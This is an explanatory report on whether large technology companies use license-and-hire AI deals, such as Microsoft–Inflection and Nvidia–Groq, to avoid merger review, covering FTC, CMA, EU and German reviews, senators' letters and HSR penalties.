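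At least one partnership let employees work inside the other company's teams. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property. A cloud company could therefore learn from a developer's engineers without hiring them. A license-and-hire deal goes further, because the startup loses its engineers.

The staff also quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said in November 2023 that Microsoft could continue OpenAI's work if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." The CMA later looked for similar continuity in the Inflection case, though with OpenAI, Microsoft claimed to have it through an investment.

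The cloud companies also received commercial information, and at least one saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. In return, developers got discounted computing power, technical support and access to customers through the cloud platforms. Both sides could also benefit from designing AI chips together.

### The risks the staff identified

FTC staff thought a cloud company might limit other developers' access to computing power to favor its partner. One cloud company had written in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of computing. Spending commitments and technical differences could also make it hard for a developer to change providers. OpenAI still appeared to be moving its systems to Microsoft's cloud in December 2020, 17 months after their partnership began. A cloud company could also use its partner's confidential information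 to build competing products.

The staff presented all of these as possibilities. They wrote that testing the effects on competition would require evidence from other companies and was beyond the scope of their work. The report's cover also states that it does not assess whether anyone acted illegally, so the study neither found a violation nor cleared the companies.

The FTC staff report is relevant to license-and-hire deals mainly for a short passage on talent. The staff described engineers who could build large AI models as scarce and called it an "open question" whether partnerships might concentrate access to them in a few firms. They cited the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals as examples of startup leaders moving into senior jobs at cloud companies. For instance, Character.AI's former chief executive, Noam Shazeer, had become one of three people leading work on Google's Gemini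 models.

These examples show that important people moved, but they are not evidence that other developers then found it harder to hire. The staff took the examples from company announcements and news articles. None of the three startups had received an order, and the orders to the large companies concerned their relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The staff also compared the AI deals with earlier acquisitions. An FTC study published in 2021 found 616 transactions by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft that did not require an HSR filing. Of these, 94 were above the size threshold but could go unreported because of other criteria or exemptions. More than three quarters of the transactions included non-compete clauses for founders and key employees.

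### The commissioners' statements

The commissioners voted 5–0 to let the staff publish the report. In the FTC's announcement, Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said the report showed how partnerships could lock developers in, deprive startups of key inputs and reveal sensitive information.

Ferguson and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak supported publication but dissented from the section on risks. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry's future. He advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". That section includes the passage on talent, so two of the five commissioners rejected the part of the report most relevant to license-and-hire deals.

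In the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), Holyoak shared these concerns but thought the report improved understanding of important partnerships. She suggested that future work might examine whether agreements between cloud companies and AI developers lead to restrictions on speech in consumer products.

Ferguson objected to predicting harm from so little evidence. In the same statement, he wrote that the FTC must make sure large technology companies do not control AI innovators in order to blunt competition from them. He became chair soon afterwards, and the FTC's broad investigation of Microsoft continued.

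## Do these deals evade merger review?

Critics say that large AI companies use license-and-hire deals to evade merger review. This charge combines three claims: the deals escaped review before closing, the companies structured them to escape it, and a review would have found harm to competition. An agency can tell whether a deal escaped review from the filing rules and the deal's terms alone. To prove purpose, it needs evidence of why the buyer chose the structure, usually from internal documents. Harm depends on the market and on how strong a competitor the startup was. Purpose and harm need separate proof, because a company could avoid a review that it would easily have passed, and a deal that badly damaged competition could need no filing for reasons unrelated to evasion.

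### The senators' case

Senators Ron Wyden, Peter Welch and Elizabeth Warren (2024) wrote to the FTC and the DOJ on 11 July 2024, thirteen days after Adept announced its deal with Amazon. They argued that Amazon had "effectively acquired" Adept without the filing that an ordinary acquihire would have required, and cited a report that "close to 66%" of Adept's employees had gone to Amazon. They also saw a conflict of interest because Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which was competing with Adept to build large general-purpose models. News of an FTC inquiry followed within a week, and the senators later took credit for it.

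Warren, Wyden and Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the agencies again on 4 February 2026. They called three newer deals "de facto mergers" and urged the agencies to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law. Google had paid $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, and hire its founders and research team. Meta had paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. The third deal was between the chipmaker Nvidia and the startup Groq.

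The senators used Scale AI to show what can happen to the company left behind. Within weeks of Meta's deal, Scale AI cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors. Google, its largest customer, and many others left because they now saw it as part of Meta. But they may have been reacting to Meta's purchase of nearly half the company, which a buyer in a license-and-hire deal does not make. Windsurf is a closer comparison, and it did better. Cognition, another AI coding company, bought what remained of it in the same month.

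In that letter and a later one to Nvidia, the senators quoted the FTC's rule against avoidance devices but replaced its reference to the HSR Act with "[antitrust law]". The change makes the rule look broader than it is. The rule covers only the duty to file, so whether a deal violates it doesn't depend on whether the deal harms competition.

### Which deals escaped review

In the US, at least two of the 2024 deals probably avoided a merger filing because of their structure. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million in the Inflection deal, and a purchase of Inflection for more than $478 million would have required a filing regardless of the parties' size. Google's deal valued Character.AI at $2.5 billion. Nobody has published a price for the Adept deal, so the senators were assuming that a conventional purchase would have been large enough to require a filing.

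The deals still drew some scrutiny, since the agencies opened inquiries afterwards. But a late review is a poor substitute for one before the deal when the buyer mainly gets a team, because a court can't order engineers to return to a former employer the way it can order a company to sell shares or a factory.

Microsoft's deal with Inflection also went unreviewed in the EU and Germany, for a different reason. The European Commission (2024) considered the deal a concentration, the EU's term for a merger, but it fell below the EU's thresholds. Seven member states had asked the Commission to examine it anyway, under a provision that lets national authorities refer deals to the Commission. On 3 September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the biotech companies Illumina and GRAIL that a country cannot refer a deal it has no power to review. All seven then withdrew their requests.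 The Dutch authority (ACM), which had been worried about innovation and choice in AI, complained in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* that the ruling had taken away its chance to have the deal assessed, and called for a new power.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, then had to decide whether it could act alone. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), it concluded that Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders together amounted to a de facto takeover, which German merger law covers. German law also has a threshold based on the price of a deal, meant for targets with little revenue, and Microsoft had paid more than the required €400 million. But the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users, so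 the Bundeskartellamt dropped the case.

The British, German and EU authorities therefore all treated the deal as a merger, but only the CMA could review it. An outright purchase of Inflection would also have fallen short of the EU and German thresholds because Inflection's presence there was too small, so changing the definition of a merger would not have helped. The Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, has proposed lowering the price threshold to €300 million and counting a target's potential future operations in Germany, according to Noerr's *aqui hire the microsoft inflection case and its implications*. Only the second change could have affected the outcome for Inflection, because the deal's price was already high enough.

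### Did the companies intend to avoid review?

Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told Bloomberg Television on 16 January 2026 that the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" to make sure they were not a way around merger review. According to Asianet Newsable, he blamed the Biden administration's aggressive antitrust enforcement for prompting companies to adopt the workaround.

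Ferguson meant this as criticism of his predecessors, but it also supports the charge of deliberate evasion, because companies that chose the structure out of fear of merger enforcement would have chosen it to avoid review. However, this was his opinion of their motives, and the reports of the interview mention no supporting documents or testimony.

His explanation only partly fits the timing. The Windsurf and Groq deals came after the Biden administration had left office, although companies may have expected tough enforcement to continue, and the FTC's broad investigation of Microsoft gave them some reason to. The suspicion that technology companies structure deals to avoid formal merger review is also older than most of the policy he blamed. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* notes that Rohit Chopra raised this concern in 2021, when he was an FTC commissioner.

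A buyer can have other reasons to prefer a license and job offers to a purchase. It may not want the startup's products, customers or legal liabilities. Microsoft gave the CMA a reason like this, which the CMA only partly accepted. A buyer may also want to move quickly, even if it expects to win clearance. But under the test FTC staff proposed after the Canon case, avoiding the delay of a filing would count against the buyer.

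A memo containing the words "this structure avoids an HSR filing" would be damaging but might not prove a violation. A company that relied on the FTC staff's long-standing advice about hiring and non-exclusive licenses could argue that the deal never required a filing. The agencies would still have to show that the deal was an acquisition of assets.

### Would a review have found harm?

The CMA is the only authority known to have completed a merger review of any of the three 2024 deals, and it cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Two months earlier, Wyden, Welch and Warren had written that the deal "effectively eliminated a major competitor" to OpenAI. They pointed out that Inflection was one of the three best-funded generative AI startups at the end of 2023. Funding reflects what investors expected from the company, whereas the CMA looked at how few people used its chatbot.

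Adept and Character.AI were also weak commercially, which makes it less likely that a US agency would have tried to block either deal. But a target's struggles do not exempt a large acquisition from the HSR Act's filing requirement.

Defenders of the deals also say that workers are free to change jobs. Engineers do benefit when companies compete to hire them, and a rule that treated every group departure as a merger would hurt them. But in ordinary recruitment the new employer does not pay the old one hundreds of millions of dollars. An agency could require a filing only when such a payment accompanies the departure of most of a startup's staff.

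Another reply is that a non-exclusive license leaves the startup free to compete and to license its technology to others. In a March letter to Nvidia, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) answered that the license becomes less valuable to other companies once the key engineers leave, because the startup will innovate more slowly. The loss in value depends on who stays and how quickly the technology becomes outdated. The CMA thought this happens quickly with AI technology, which supports the critics' argument.

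Finally, investors need a way to get their money out. If large companies could not buy startups or hire their teams, investors might fund fewer challengers. This argument bears on how strictly agencies should judge mergers, but it is a weaker objection to requiring a filing, because a filing only delays a sale unless an agency then challenges it. The delay can still hurt an AI startup, whose engineers may leave while they wait.

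### Nvidia and Groq

The critics' strongest example is Nvidia's deal with Groq, which came after the three deals from 2024. Groq designs chips for inference, or running AI models after training. On 24 December 2025, it announced that Nvidia would take a non-exclusive license to its technology and hire its founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff. Groq would remain a separate company.

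The press put the price at $20 billion, but Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year, for a total of $17 billion. The higher figure may include pay for the people Nvidia hired, but this is unconfirmed.

In its accounts, Nvidia valued Groq's existing technology at $2.5 billion, based on the cost of recreating it. It recorded another $14.4 billion, about 85% of the price, as goodwill, mainly for the workforce and the future development of the licensed technology. US accounting rules allow a company to record goodwill only when it acquires a business, not when it buys separate assets. For accounting purposes, Nvidia had therefore acquired a business, even though it bought no shares, existing products or customer contracts.

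This is good evidence for the senators' claim that Nvidia acquired Groq "in all but name", and it fits the CMA's view of what an AI business consists of. It does not settle whether the deal required a filing, because accounting standards and the HSR Act serve different purposes. Nvidia could cite the figures in its defense, as evidence that it paid mostly for people, whom FTC staff do not count as assets.

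The annual report adds that the goodwill is tax deductible, which it usually would not be if Nvidia had bought Groq's shares. A tax advantage unrelated to merger review would be a legitimate reason for the structure under the test FTC staff proposed. But a conventional purchase of Groq's business assets could bring the same deduction, and a purchase of that size would ordinarily need a merger filing. Tax could therefore explain why Nvidia did not buy shares, but not why it took a non-exclusive license.

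Nvidia also gained time. It had closed the deal by the end of its financial year on 25 January 2026, at most 32 days after the announcement. If it had filed and received a second request, it would almost certainly have waited longer.

In their letter of 19 March 2026, Warren and Blumenthal asked Nvidia whether it had structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. They also asked what share of Groq's workforce it was hiring, who would own the chip designs and whether other companies could still license them. An agency would need these facts to judge whether the license was non-exclusive in practice.

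By then the DOJ was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The article relayed a New York Times report of 9 September, which cited two unnamed people. According to that report, the DOJ began investigating soon after the deal was announced the previous December and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The report said the department could seek a fine but was unlikely to try to unwind the deal. No outcome is publicly known as of December 2026.

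An Nvidia spokesperson called Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed", one that rewards entrepreneurs and benefits consumers. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* points out that this defends the result but doesn't address why Nvidia chose the structure. It also reports that Nvidia paid $6 billion to license technology from the AI company Poolside and hired 109 of its staff. The senators mention a similar deal in September 2025 with Enfabrica, which makes technology for connecting AI chips. Repeated use of the structure suggests a deliberate policy, but it is weak evidence of evasion, because a company with an innocent reason for the structure would also use it more than once.

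The evidence of possible harm is stronger for Nvidia's deal with Groq than for the Inflection deal. According to the senators' letter, Nvidia had about 90% of the market for high-end data center GPUs, the general-purpose chips on which most AI runs, and Groq offered a cheaper alternative for some inference work. Some of the evidence comes from interested parties. Groq claimed its chips were up to ten times more energy-efficient than GPUs, and one of its investors said customers found them much faster and cheaper.

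OpenAI's conduct is stronger evidence. OpenAI, a large customer, had reportedly considered using Groq's chips for some of its inference, but the talks ended after the Nvidia deal. In February 2026 it announced three gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia, the market leader. The CMA found nothing comparable for Inflection. OpenAI might have chosen Nvidia anyway, and it could still turn to other chipmakers.

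A full review would also have to consider the deal's benefits. On 16 March 2026, less than three months after the deal, Nvidia announced an inference processor that uses Groq's technology. Nvidia can probably get that technology to far more customers than Groq could have reached alone. The agency would have to weigh that benefit against what Groq might have achieved as a competitor, and nobody outside the companies has the evidence to do that well. Nvidia left Groq's past results out of its accounts because they were too small to be material, but a young company's current sales don't reliably indicate how strong a competitor it could become.

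Groq still exists. The Next Web reported in September that the company had been raising $650 million to rebuild around its remaining staff and business. Groq needed this money so soon after Nvidia paid $13 billion that most of the payment probably went to shareholders and employees. If so, Groq is legally free to compete but has to start again with much less money than the deal's price implies.

### What a missed filing could cost

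The maximum civil penalty for failing to file is $53,088 a day, according to Orrick's *HSR Filing Thresholds, Filing Fees and Penalties to Increase for 2026* (2026). The rate has not risen since 2025 because the White House Office of Management and Budget cancelled the 2026 increase for all agencies. A government shutdown had left officials without the October inflation figures they needed, according to the office's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

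The maximum penalty for a year is $53,088 × 365, or $19,377,120. That is more than the record $12 million settlement of July 2026, and nearly eight times the $2.46 million fee for filing a deal of this size in 2026. But it is only about 0.11% of a price of $17 billion, or 0.10% of $20 billion. Nvidia would have to stay in violation for almost nine years before the penalty reached 1% of the lower price. For a $650 million deal like Microsoft's, the maximum penalty for a year would be about 3% of the price.

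If the DOJ decided that Nvidia should have filed, the fine alone would do little to deter a company of its size. Losing the deal would be a much greater threat, but the DOJ reportedly does not plan to seek that. A finding against Nvidia could still matter to other companies, because they would learn from it that similar deals need a filing.

### The US filing duty since 2024

As of December 2026, no new rule, guidance or statute requiring filings for license-and-hire deals is publicly known. In January Ferguson said the FTC might consider "additional guidance" on how it understands acquihires, according to Mintz. He doubted formal rulemaking was the best solution because the concerns vary from deal to deal. He left open when hiring a team becomes an acquisition of assets.

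In July 2026 the DOJ introduced a model agreement on the timing of merger reviews. Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews* describes it as an effort to focus investigations on the key issues early. The agreement affects how the department handles a review, but not which deals companies must report.

The FTC could change its staff's position on hiring and non-exclusive licenses by issuing guidance, which would be quicker than writing a rule. Companies would then find it harder to claim that they had relied on the old position. But guidance cannot widen the scope of the HSR Act, and a company could still ask a court to decide whether a team and its know-how are "assets". Congress could settle that question by amending the Act.
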